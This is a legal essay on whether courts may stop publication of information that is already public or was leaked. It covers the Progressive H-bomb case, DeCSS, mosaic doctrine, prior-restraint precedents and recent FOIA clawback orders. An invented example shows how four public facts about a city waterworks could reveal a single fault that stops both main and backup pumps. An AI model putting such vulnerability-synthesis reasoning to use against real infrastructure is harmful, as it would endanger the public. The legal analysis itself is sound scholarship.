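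Three months before *Florida Star*, the same Court took a different view of scattered public records in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The Court held that the FBI could refuse to release its computerised summary, even though individual arrests and convictions are often on file in courthouses and police stations. It reasoned that the separate records are hard to find, which gives people some privacy in practice. Lawyers call this "practical obscurity".

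Hand had taken the opposite approach in *Heine*, treating facts as public no matter how much work it took to collect them. The two rulings are compatible because they answer different legal questions. Stevens was deciding what the government had to release under a statute with a privacy exemption. He did not suggest that a state could punish a journalist who had visited the courthouses and written the summary herself. A government lawyer could still use Stevens's reasoning to argue that republication causes harm. Instructions in a forgotten journal probably help fewer people than the same instructions on a popular website, so republishing them may do damage that the first publication did not.

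### When copying destroys a trade secret

Companies have less control than governments over whether their leaked information still counts as secret. The DVD Copy Control Association licensed the encryption system that stopped people from copying films on DVD. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, posted DeCSS, a program that defeated the encryption. The association alleged that someone had worked out the method by taking apart licensed software in breach of its licence terms. Andrew Bunner and many others put the program on their own websites, and in January 2000 a California judge ordered them to take it down while the case continued.

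The California Supreme Court ruled in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003) that the First Amendment did not forbid an order barring Andrew Bunner from posting DVD decryption code online. It assumed, as the trial judge had found, that the information was still a trade secret and that Bunner had reason to know somebody had obtained it improperly. It then sent the case back to a lower appeals court to check whether the evidence supported those findings.

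In 2004 that court found that it did not. Hundreds of websites had posted the program before the association sued, to an audience eager to have it, so there was probably no secret left for an injunction to protect. The judges did not hold that every online posting destroys a secret. A secret can survive a brief or obscure posting, because the competitors who could profit from the information may never learn of it.

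The trial judge had worried that such a rule would reward thieves for spreading stolen information as fast as possible. This is a fair objection, though the person who first takes a secret can still owe damages after an injunction is no longer available. Bunner benefited from mass copying that the owner had never authorised and had gone to court to stop, whereas in *Knopf* Marchetti could not rely on a press report unless the government had officially released the information.

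### Why the speaker matters

A newspaper can print a fact that a retired official cannot then repeat. This rule makes most sense when the official's word adds to what is already public. Suppose five published papers each suggest a different way to make a weapon work. A former weapons engineer who says which one is right saves readers years of failed experiments, even if the whole method is already in print.

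That justification weakens when readers can check the information themselves. Running a program for breaking into a computer shows whether it works, regardless of the author's career. The only justification left is then the author's promise of secrecy. Haynsworth thought that promise was enough, since Marchetti could have refused to sign it and would then never have seen the secrets. This is a reasonable basis for holding insiders to their word, but it doesn't show that the information is still secret.

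The insider rule also gives the government an advantage in public debate. Haynsworth mentioned that officials had disclosed the development of missiles with multiple warheads in order to resist pressure for more missiles. That counted as official disclosure, but a former official who wanted to correct the government's account with facts from the press would have needed permission. The exception for universally known facts could reduce this unfairness if judges were willing to apply it. British courts faced the same difficulty over *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that was on sale abroad.

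An outsider who worked from published sources has made no promise of secrecy and lacks an insider's added credibility. But if the government asks a court to stop the outsider's article because it is accurate, the request may give readers a reason to believe that article over other accounts.

### A short guide

| Situation | When the information counts as public | Effect of a widely read leak |
|---|---|---|
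| A former official bound by a secrecy agreement wants to publish | When the government has officially released it (*Knopf*); an author who promised to submit everything must still do so (*Snepp*) | None |
| A citizen asks an agency for a record | When the agency has officially released matching information in equal detail (*Fitzgibbon*) | None |
| Prosecutors bring an Espionage Act charge over a classified document | When the government has released the information or never guarded it (*Squillacote*) | Little in the Fourth Circuit; other circuits could disagree |
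| An outsider gathers facts from open sources | When the sources are lawful and the government has not tried to guard the facts (*Heine*) | Unsettled if the government still guards the facts |
| An outsider publishes truthful information, lawfully obtained, on a public matter | It need not be public already; the state must show an interest of the highest order (*Daily Mail*) | Strengthens the publisher's case |
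| A company sues over a trade secret | When the people who could profit from it generally know it (*Bunner*) | Can end the secret |
| Anyone publishes nuclear weapons data | When officials have declassified it | None under the Atomic Energy Act; the First Amendment question is open |

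## Whether a new combination of public facts can be kept secret

Learned Hand found no espionage in Heine's reports, although Heine had sorted and condensed the facts in them. But in 1979, in its case against *The Progressive*, the US government argued that a magazine article could be secret even though much of its content was already in print. The case is still the main authority for that argument, but the judge who ruled for the government did not rely on it alone.

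### How Morland put the article together

Howard Morland, an anti-nuclear campaigner with a degree in economics and a few undergraduate science courses, had never held a security clearance. According to Morland (2005), his search began in January 1978, when he asked a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anyone knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb. A student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government makes bomb components, offered an answer. Morland compared it with two encyclopedias and interviewed five prominent scientists, but each either did not know the secret or was unwilling to help. That spring *The Progressive* gave him $500 for travel, and he took the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made parts for the bomb.

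Morland drew one possible design after another and showed some to experts. George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had challenged his students for years to work out the secret, told him one design probably would not work. In November 1978 Morland showed an encyclopedia drawing to a veteran of the wartime bomb project and asked him to add some detail. The man mentioned something the drawing lacked, and Morland says the rest then came to him "in a flash".

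Morland's article drew on conversations, factory visits and his own guesses as well as published facts, and at least one useful hint came from a man who had worked on nuclear weapons. Morland wanted to promote disarmament and hoped to provoke a test case against the Atomic Energy Act.

### From the magazine to the court

The text reached the government in two ways. Sam Day, the magazine's managing editor, showed Rathjens the drawings, and Rathjens sent them to Washington. On 27 February 1979 the magazine itself delivered the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its technical accuracy.

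Warren, the trial judge, recorded what happened next in his findings. On 1 March the department's general counsel told the editors by telephone that the article contained Restricted Data and asked them not to publish it. The next day an assistant secretary offered to help them rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued the following day.

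The local federal judge stepped aside, and Warren took over the case. He issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and later extended it to 26 March to give both sides more time. On 26 March he proposed that two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge mediate and report back within ten days. The magazine's lawyer answered that the editors would not compromise their First Amendment rights, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. Warren said he was disappointed and issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the Restricted Data in the article.

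Much of the case took place in secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances, but Morland and the editors refused them because they would have had to promise secrecy. The lawyers therefore could not tell their clients what they had learned. On 21 March, in a secret filing, the defence listed three concepts it thought the government objected to. The next day the department's classification director replied with a slightly different list of three, and both sides argued about those for the rest of the case. Morland did not find out what they were until September, after the government had given up.

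### The disagreement between the experts

Warren decided the case on written statements. He turned down a suggestion to appoint a panel of experts to advise him because he thought it would only add to the opinions he already had.

The Secretaries of State and Defense swore that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread to more countries. Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote in support of the government that the article described the essential design of the weapon. He said this information was not in the public literature and, he believed, was not known to scientists outside the government weapons programmes. One government witness acknowledged having no scientific training, according to *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a published set of extracts from the statements. The magazine's witnesses included Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, who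 said that a competent physicist could derive the same information from an encyclopedia article.

Bethe continued the argument in private with Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory who supported publication. Morland (2002) published their ten letters in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. Kidder sent Bethe several articles published before Morland's. They largely agreed about what each article contained on its own but disagreed about whether anyone would put the articles together.

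Kidder argued that a government that seriously wanted a hydrogen bomb would appoint a competent team to search the literature. He said there was no chance that such a team would miss the articles or fail to draw the right conclusion. One of his exhibits was a secret 1977 letter in which his laboratory's classification officer told Washington that foreign scientists without clearances already understood one of the ideas.

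Bethe thought a reader would have to be "very astute" to make the connection, and he doubted that the most creative scientists read that sort of magazine. By his count, France took ten years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, despite its excellent physicists. He worried most about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists were competent but might not find the main idea on their own. Kidder replied that if the secret was as vital as three cabinet secretaries had sworn, no country would look for it in an amateurish way.

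Kidder also pointed out that the government itself had told the world that a man with an economics degree had found the secret. Bethe agreed that the publicity gave other countries a reason to look for it. But he asked whether the government should then let any major military secret be published for fear of drawing attention to it. He compared the foreign scientists' knowledge to a "slow leak" and the publication of Morland's article to a "blow-out".

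The court never saw the letters between Bethe and Kidder. They end with a short, undated note in which Bethe told Kidder that he was right about two of the published items but still wrong about France. Kidder believes Bethe was conceding that the secret had been public for years. The note is too brief to prove that, but it shows that the government's most eminent witness had changed his mind about part of the evidence.

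### What Warren decided

The government acknowledged that some of the information was public but claimed the power to censor material from public sources if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate and irreparable harm. It said the danger came from the article's account of concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

Warren agreed that skill in putting facts together mattered. An author had to recognise which facts were relevant, ask the right questions and make good guesses. Warren's example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The photograph was public, but most people who looked at it would not have learned how powerful the explosion was.

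Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also requires large industry and many capable scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and so get the weapon sooner. He found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type that the United States used. On this view, Morland contributed partly by choosing the right design from several candidates.

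But in June Warren explained that the injunction had depended heavily on concepts he could not find in public sources. Two of the three concepts might already have been public in March, he wrote, but the third was not, and its secrecy was important enough to justify the injunction. He also stressed that only Morland had described all three accurately and in detail. His order therefore does not establish that a court may suppress an article in which every fact is already public. Zhang and Henderson's commentary could give that impression, because it describes Morland's information as publicly available and emphasises his synthesis of it.

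Warren said little about the publisher's state of mind. He found that the defendants had the "reason to believe" that the Atomic Energy Act requires, but he did not identify the evidence for it. He may have been thinking of the warnings that officials gave the editors on 1 and 2 March. If a warning is enough, however, the government can satisfy the requirement in any case by warning the publisher.

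Warren then had to explain why he was granting an injunction when the Supreme Court had refused one in the Pentagon Papers case. He gave three reasons:

- The Pentagon Papers were a history of events three to twenty years old.
- The government had shown no real threat to national security in that case beyond possible embarrassment.
- Congress had passed a statute on nuclear data.

The first and third differences are real, although Warren said he would have granted the injunction even without the statute. The second is doubtful, since Justices White and Stewart had expected publication of the Pentagon Papers to harm the country.

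Warren seems to have decided the case by comparing the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. If he wrongly allowed it, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning is understandable for a hydrogen bomb, but it gives very little weight to how likely the disaster is. His findings have the same problem. He wrote that the article *could* help certain countries build the weapon sooner, and a few paragraphs later that publication *will* result in direct and immediate damage.

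### How the case collapsed

In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found an old weapons report on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library, and copies soon reached newspapers. It was one of two reports there that the government had declassified by mistake. GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), an investigation by the auditing office of Congress, traced such errors to a programme in which officials had taken many shortcuts to declassify nearly 1.5 million documents between 1971 and 1976.

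Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts in connection with a nuclear weapon, so the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. It also cited newspaper and magazine articles. According to *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account, the court record contained more than 25 earlier publications and broadcasts that gave one or more of the concepts.

Warren refused on 15 June. He dismissed the press articles as speculation that touched on the key idea only vaguely. He held that the accidental declassification of the library reports had not put them in the public domain. He noted that the library had removed them as soon as officials discovered the mistake, but he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had already read them.

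To support this, Warren quoted the official-disclosure rule from *Knopf*, which fitted the case badly. That rule concerned former officials who had promised secrecy, and Morland had made no such promise. The rule was also based partly on readers' trust in official sources, but the library reports were themselves official documents that anyone could have read for several years. A better argument for Warren was that few people had probably seen them.

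On 21 June an appeals judge refused part of the magazine's request for a faster hearing, and the magazine turned to the Supreme Court. The U.S. Supreme Court (1979) noted that the hearing was set for 10 September and declined to step in because the magazine's lawyers had earlier given up any right to a faster schedule. The injunction stayed in force all summer.

Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had worked out his own design. In late August he described it in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to several newspapers. On Saturday 15 September the government obtained an order to stop one of them, *The Daily Californian*, from printing the letter. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which had a circulation of 11,398, published it in an eight-page special edition, according to Time's *Printing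 atomic "secrets"*.

The government dropped both cases on Monday. A Justice Department spokesman said the letter had exposed the three concepts the government was trying to protect and that the material was now widely disseminated and in the public domain, according to The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979). He said the department might still bring criminal charges, but a year later it announced it would not. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and *The Progressive* printed the article in its November issue.

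Officials also told reporters that Hansen's letter was more accurate than Morland's article. Morland disagrees, saying that the letter contained obvious errors and that the government used it as an excuse to give up. The government had changed its position on what "public" means. In June it had argued that its own reports were not in the public domain, even though library visitors had been able to read them for years. By September it accepted that an amateur's letter in a small newspaper was public, although no official had authorised its release. The legal definition of Restricted Data had not changed, but the injunction had become useless because thousands of people had the information.

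Several of the ideas in the article that the government had spent six months suppressing were wrong and would have misled anyone who tried to use them. Morland learned of the errors later, and the magazine printed a full page of corrections a month after the article appeared.

### What the ruling is worth now

Warren's order binds no other judge because it was a trial court's preliminary ruling that no higher court reviewed. It is also a weak precedent for stopping publication of a compilation made up entirely of public facts, because Warren relied on the third concept.

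When the physicist Kenneth Ford wrote a history of the hydrogen bomb, government officials asked him for extensive changes but did not try to compel them or block the book (Federation of American Scientists, *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections*, 2015). After *The New York Times* reported the dispute, the book reached first place in Amazon's physics and military technology categories. Bethe and Kidder had both recognised that an official objection can attract readers, and this one did so without a court order.

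### Compilations and mosaics outside the nuclear field

Section 1.7(e) of President Obama's executive order on classification sets the rule on compilations for most other government secrets. Officials may classify a set of individually unclassified items if the set reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and if that association or relationship itself meets the ordinary standards for classification. For example, an army might publish its suppliers' names and, separately, delivery dates, but classify a table that matches the two because it shows when a particular unit will be ready to fight.

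The condition about the separate items prevents officials from classifying a file merely because it is long or convenient. They have to identify something that the reader learns only from the combination. Like the rest of the order, the rule covers only government information. President Carter's 1978 order made this limit especially clear. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, quotes the order's rule that officials could not classify the results of private research unless the research drew on classified information the researcher had been given, or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Neither order limited the Atomic Energy Act, which is why the government could act against Morland.

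Agencies make a related argument, called the mosaic argument, when they refuse to release records. They say that a document that looks harmless on its own may reveal a secret when a foreign intelligence service combines it with other information. The leading case is *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two men had used the Freedom of Information Act to request the names of the researchers and institutions involved in MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Supreme Court allowed the agency to withhold the researchers' names. It also allowed the agency to withhold the names of universities and other institutions, because an outsider might use them to identify the researchers.

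Chief Justice Burger wrote that a detail that seems trivial to an uninformed person may matter a great deal to someone who knows the context. He thought a foreign government could learn what interests the CIA even from a list of the public sources the agency reads. He also said judges should defer to the agency's director, who knows the full context when they do not.

This deference makes the mosaic argument hard to rebut, since almost any document could reveal something when combined with others. But when the argument succeeds, the agency only withholds a document that the public does not yet have. In a dispute over publication, the author already has all the information, and the government wants to stop the author from explaining how it fits together. *Sims* does not support such an order. If a court deferred to the government in the same way in a publication case, officials could decide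 what private citizens may say about public facts.

### The student who designed a bomb

John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976, wanted to show that plutonium needed better protection. "If I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could," he said. People often cite him as proof that a student can combine public facts into a secret.

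Zhang and Henderson say the government classified Phillips's work, but this claim needs some caution because they do not name an order, a date or a responsible official. An official may have reviewed the paper and declared it secret. "Classified" might also mean only that the design fell within the definition of Restricted Data, which on the born secret reading happens without any decision. Only the first would show the government using the doctrine against a student. Phillips published a book about the episode in 1978, and the government never prosecuted him. Nobody built the device, so his paper does not prove that the design would have worked.

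### Joining four public facts

An invented example shows why it helps to ask exactly what is new. Suppose an engineer writes about a city's water supply and uses four published facts:

1. A conference paper reports that a certain timing chip fails when it overheats.
2. A manufacturer's manual lists that chip among the parts of a pump controller.
3. The city's purchasing records show that its waterworks uses this controller.
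4. A trade journal mentions that the waterworks has the same controller on its backup pumps.

Readers learn nothing about water from the first fact alone. When the engineer adds the second, they learn that the controller probably has the same weakness. This is in neither source, but most people who knew about the chip and owned the manual would see the connection. The third fact adds a location but no technical knowledge. The location makes the existing knowledge more useful to someone who wants to attack that city.

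From the first three facts, readers could assume that the backup pumps would take over if the main ones failed. The fourth lets them see that a single fault might stop both, which none of the four sources had reported. This is the sort of additional relationship that section 1.7(e) describes. If the waterworks belonged to an army base and an army engineer had written the analysis, an official could probably classify it. The order does not cover a private engineer with no duty of secrecy.

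If the engineer then buys a controller, heats it and reports that it does fail, the test result is a new fact. It removes a reader's doubt about whether the chip behaves the same way inside the controller, which the four sources could not do. Warren's missing third concept was like the test result, because he thought it was not public. The government's argument about concepts joined for the first time was closer to the step from three facts to four.

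### How far the rule should reach

Warren and Bethe were right that a good synthesis can save an adversary real work, because facts scattered across hundreds of publications are of little use to someone who does not know which ones matter. A navy lawyer made a similar point in 1950 about a paint that kept ships' hulls clean. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, he said he could hand anyone a barrel of it and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application was "a book which tells the complete story". Bethe also had a sensible reply to the objection that a hydrogen bomb requires much more than an idea. He said that secrecy was only the first line of defence, and that he wanted to keep it for as long as possible.

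But how much work a synthesis saves depends on the reader. Kidder's competent national team would have saved little. A less capable group would have saved more, but would probably have lacked the factories to build a weapon. Bethe worried about the countries in between, but the government did not show how many there were or how many months a synthesis would save them. The saving also shrinks as searching becomes easier. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can use AI models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on stopping people from acting on it.

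The larger problem is that the rule has no clear limit. Anyone who writes a textbook, encyclopedia entry or review article gathers scattered facts and tells readers which ones to believe. If a clearer or more complete account counts as new information, then the better a scholar does this work, the more likely the result is to be secret. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that the government's theory required no act of classification, so authors who had used only a public library would have no official marking to warn them.

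The Department of Energy's conduct suggests that this worry is realistic. Before the case began, a congressman submitted questions on Morland's behalf about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions. During the case, scientists at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that careless government statements had in effect confirmed Morland's design. The department classified their letter too, though neither document was a plan for a weapon.

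A narrower rule would require the government to name the specific conclusion missing from public sources and show that competent readers would not soon reach it on their own. People could then still collect and explain public facts, but a court might block publication of a real discovery about weapon design. Warren came close to this rule when he relied on the third concept. But the government can't name the missing conclusion in open court without revealing it, so it would ask for secret hearings. Writers without security clearances would then, like Morland, be forbidden to publish something that their own lawyers weren't allowed to identify for them.

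## What a court requires before it stops publication

Even if the government finds a statute that covers the publisher and can identify something in the article that readers could not get elsewhere, it must still persuade a judge to stop publication. American judges start by presuming that such an order is unconstitutional.

### Near and the troop-movements exception

The presumption against prior restraints comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near published *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that accused the police chief of illicit dealings with gangsters. A county attorney won a permanent injunction against the paper under a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. A publisher could avoid an injunction by showing that his articles were true and that he had printed them with good motives. In the edited opinion in Open Casebook's *Prior Restraints*,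 Chief Justice Hughes calls this "of the essence of censorship". Officials who thought the paper had lied about them could sue for libel. Hughes also rejected the argument that scandal might provoke violence, because that reasoning would let a town ban any newspaper that made residents angry enough to become violent.

Hughes allowed exceptions to the rule. In wartime, he wrote, nobody would question the government's power to stop publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". He also mentioned obscenity and incitement to violence. Near's newspaper involved none of these, so the court did not need the passage to decide the case, but later judges have treated the troop example as the model for a lawful restraint.

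A ship's sailing date is a narrow model for dangerous technical information. An enemy submarine can use the date at once, without further research, and the date is worthless after the ship arrives. Technical instructions may stay useful for decades, but somebody has to decide to follow them, and often has to find materials and learn skills first. Judge Warren compared *The Progressive*'s article to a report of troop movements, although any country that used it would have needed years to build a bomb.

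### The Pentagon Papers opinions

Daniel Ellsberg, a former military analyst, spent months photocopying the secret 7,000-page history of the Vietnam War. *The New York Times* began publishing articles based on it on 13 June 1971. Open Casebook recounts that the Attorney General sent a telegram the next night asking the paper to stop. The paper refused, and on 15 June Judge Gurfein issued a temporary restraining order. A few days later he declined to replace it with an injunction, but the appeals court kept the order in force while it considered the case. Meanwhile, *The Washington Post* had obtained its own copy and started publishing. Ellsberg's material also reached almost 20 other newspapers.

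The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers on 30 June, by six votes to three. In a joint opinion only a few paragraphs long, the majority said that the government bears a heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint and had not met it. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions, and lawyers have had to extract a test from those.

Justices Black and Douglas would not have allowed an injunction against publishing news at all. Justice Brennan would have allowed one only if the government proved that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He applied this standard to temporary orders too, so in his view the newspapers should never have had to stop publishing while the courts deliberated. He accepted that the government might be justified in suppressing information that would set off a nuclear holocaust,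 even in peacetime.

In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, thought the government was probably right that some of the documents should stay secret. But he could not say that disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its ...". Both justices also relied on the fact that no statute authorised the injunction. Since Black and Douglas would have rejected any injunction, the government could have won only by persuading justices like Stewart and White. This is probably why later courts have often borrowed Stewart's wording.

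The government must meet every part of Justice Stewart's test. "Surely" concerns how likely the harm is. "Direct" and "immediate" exclude harm that depends on a long series of decisions by other people, and these are usually the hardest requirements for the government to meet in a case about technical instructions. "Irreparable" excludes harm that someone could put right afterwards, such as the exposure of a weak password that its owner can change.

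The three dissenters objected to the speed of the case, which went from first order to final ruling in 15 days. Justice Harlan would have let judges check only that the subject concerned foreign affairs and that the Secretary of State or Defense had personally decided that disclosure would cause irreparable harm. The government would almost never lose under that test.

### Nebraska Press and the three questions

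In October 1975 police arrested a man for murdering six members of a family in Sutherland, Nebraska. To protect his trial, Judge Hugh Stuart barred reporters from publishing the man's confession and other facts that strongly implicated him. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the order in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976). Chief Justice Burger, who had dissented in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote for the Court that a prior restraint stops speech rather than merely discouraging it, as the threat of later punishment does.

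Burger borrowed his approach from Learned Hand, who had proposed in another case that judges weigh how grave a harm is, discounted by how unlikely it is. He then asked three questions:

1. How much news coverage was there, and what would it probably do to the trial?
2. Could the judge protect the trial in some other way?
3. Would the order actually prevent the harm?

Stuart had not shown that other methods would fail. He could have moved the trial, delayed it, or questioned potential jurors about what they had read. Burger also doubted that the order would work. It could not easily bind news organisations outside the court's territory, and in such a small town people would talk about the murders whatever the newspapers printed. Rumours might well do the defendant more harm than accurate reports. The Court also held that the judge could not forbid the press to report evidence witnesses gave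 at an open hearing.

Burger wrote the questions for criminal trials, but they fit technical information fairly well. A judge can ask how likely the publication is to lead to serious harm, and whether the government could instead fix the flaw, warn those at risk or guard the necessary materials. The third question, how well an order would prevent the harm, matters most when some of the information is already public.

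### When an order would be futile

An American injunction binds the people it names, those who work for them, and anyone who knowingly helps them. Anyone else with a separate copy remains free to publish, which is why the order against *The Daily Californian* did not stop the *Madison Press Connection* from printing Charles Hansen's letter about the hydrogen bomb.

White wrote in 1971 that many unauthorised people already had the Pentagon Papers, and that it was "doubtful at best" that an order against these or other newspapers could prevent the expected damage. He did not base his vote on that point alone, and in most cases futility has been one of several reasons for refusing an order.

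*Bank Julius Baer v. WikiLeaks* (2008) shows that an order can backfire. The Swiss bank sued in San Francisco after WikiLeaks, a website for leaked documents, posted records about clients of the bank's Cayman Islands branch. WikiLeaks did not appear in court. The company that had registered the site's web address agreed to disable it, and Judge Jeffrey White made that agreement an order. A separate temporary order told WikiLeaks to stop distributing the documents. Readers could still reach the site by typing its numerical address or visiting copies hosted in other countries, and news of the order attracted more readers.

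Two weeks later the judge lifted the order against the web address and refused to issue a new injunction. He doubted that he had jurisdiction and thought the orders might violate the First Amendment. He also found that an injunction would no longer protect the clients' privacy, because the information was already public. The bank dropped its case within days.

The judge in *MBTA v. Anderson* decided a different question, though people often mention the case in this context. In August 2008, three students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to describe weaknesses in Boston's transit cards at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority sued them two days before the talk. The next day, a federal judge ordered them not to provide information that would materially help anyone defeat the fare system's security. By then the organisers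 had given attendees the students' slides on a disc. The authority had also included in its public court filings a confidential report by the students, which contained details that the slides left out.

The students cancelled the talk. Ten days after the first order, another judge, George O'Toole, refused to keep it in place. The authority had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that punishes people who transmit harmful programs or information to a computer. O'Toole thought the law probably did not apply to people giving a talk to an audience, so he did not need to decide whether the order violated the First Amendment or whether the circulation of the slides had made it pointless. The students had said they would withhold some of the details needed to get free rides. An order limited to those details might still have been useful if the authority had not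 filed the report in public.

A court can refuse an injunction as futile even against someone who promised secrecy. In June 2020 the government tried to stop publication of a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser who had agreed to submit his writing for review. Judge Royce Lamberth thought Bolton had probably broken that agreement and might have harmed national security. But the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies, and reporters were quoting from them. Lamberth refused the injunction, writing that "the damage is done." He warned Bolton that he could still lose his profits, as Frank Snepp had, and face prosecution. So the official-disclosure rule from *Knopf* does not guarantee the government an injunction, because a judge must still consider what the order would achieve.

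A government can argue that an order slows the spread of information even when it can't stop it completely, and sometimes it does. The injunction against *The Progressive* kept Morland's article out of print for about six months. This argument is most convincing when few people have copies and the people the government fears are not among them. It is much weaker once the material is on thousands of computers, because anyone who wants it only has to find one copy.

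### Records released by mistake

An order is more likely to work when the government has given the material to a single recipient, as the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) did in September 2023. Gun Owners of America, a lobbying group, and its sister foundation had sued for records about the use of the FBI's background check system to monitor gun buyers. ATF sent the records in 13 batches. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellees* (2025), the last batch was a 115-page file in which red boxes marked the passages to be withheld but did not permanently conceal them.

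The groups' lawyer told ATF about the mistake. The agency sent a corrected file and asked the groups to delete the first one, but they did not agree. Judge Amy Berman Jackson then temporarily barred them from disclosing or using the contents of the first file.

In January 2025 the D.C. Circuit decided a similar dispute, *Human Rights Defense Center v. U.S. Park Police*. A trial judge had ordered an advocacy group "not to disclose, disseminate, or make use" of information that the police said they had released by accident, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *HRDC v. U.S. Park Police*. The appeals court struck down that part of the order. It held that judges in freedom of information cases have no inherent authority, meaning power they hold simply because they are judges, to order the return or destruction of released records. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's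 *D.C. Circuit Rules "Clawback" Orders Foreclosed by the FOIA* (2025) reported that the court thought these orders mainly served to fill a perceived gap in the statute.

Gun Owners of America asked Jackson to lift her order that March, according to AmmoLand's *GOA Sues the ATF to Lift Gag Order* (2025). In July she made it permanent instead. She relied on the court's equitable authority (its power to create a fair remedy), which she derived from the Freedom of Information Act. The American Society of Access Professionals' *FOIA Court Case Presentation Materials* (2026), a training digest for people who handle records requests, says that she distinguished the Park Police ruling "with some difficulty".

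Jackson also held that her order was not an unconstitutional prior restraint, because the groups had no right to the exempt material. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Florida Star*, since the newspaper there had no right to the victim's name either. If lack of a right to the information were enough, the government could stop publication of almost any leak without proving harm.

A better argument for Jackson's order comes from *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984). The Supreme Court held that a judge may forbid a newspaper from publishing information it obtained only by using the court's power to make its opponent disclose evidence. The newspaper could still publish the same facts if it learned them elsewhere. Gun Owners of America's *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025) answers that a statute, not a court order, requires agencies to produce records. This seems right, since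 ATF would have owed the groups the same records even if it had met its deadline and they had never sued.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and 25 news organisations supported the groups on appeal. They warned that agencies would have a reason to ignore requests until someone sued, because the agencies could then ask a judge to take back anything they regretted releasing (Reporters Committee, *Gun Owners of America v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives*, 2025).

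The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Jackson's order in October 2025. Two months later, ATF sent the groups the 115 pages again. This time it redacted the personal details, which the groups had already agreed to destroy, but left visible the gun-tracing data and investigative methods it had fought to protect. The U.S. Department of Justice then argued that the court had nothing left to decide about the visible material. Pratt (2026), testifying to a Senate committee for Gun Owners of America, complained that the group could not use the new file without breaking the order.

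At the hearing on 29 January 2026, the three judges seemed doubtful that they could reverse Jackson, according to Courthouse News Service's *Gunowners rip ATF clawback order for unredacted document* (2026). One asked whether a court could order the return of classified documents released by mistake. The groups' lawyer thought the government would probably not get such an order in a freedom of information case. He also said he did not know how to obey an order not to use what he had already read.

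The court had apparently still not ruled on the appeal in mid-April, when Pratt urged the Justice Department to stop defending the order. If the judges accept the department's argument, they could resolve most of the case without deciding whether the First Amendment allows an agency to silence someone it sent a secret to by mistake.

### Safeguards for licensing

Under a licensing rule, an official can keep something out of print simply by doing nothing. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) deals with this danger.

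Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland convicted him, though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It accepted that a state could require exhibitors to submit films in advance, but only under a procedure that kept the risk of censorship small.

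First, the censor must bear the burden of proving that the Constitution does not protect the film. Second, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the showing within a short period fixed by law. Any restraint in the meantime may only preserve the existing situation and must be as brief as possible. Third, the court must decide promptly. Maryland's scheme failed on all these points. An exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to bring the appeal himself, and the law set no deadline for a ruling.

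Judges have adapted these safeguards to secrecy orders. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand customer records from a telephone or internet company, and can forbid the company to reveal that it received one. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit said the government could make this system constitutional by going to court itself whenever a company objected. It suggested giving the government 30 days to start the case and the court another 60 to decide it. A film censor would get much less time, which suggests that judges will allow more when the subject is national security.

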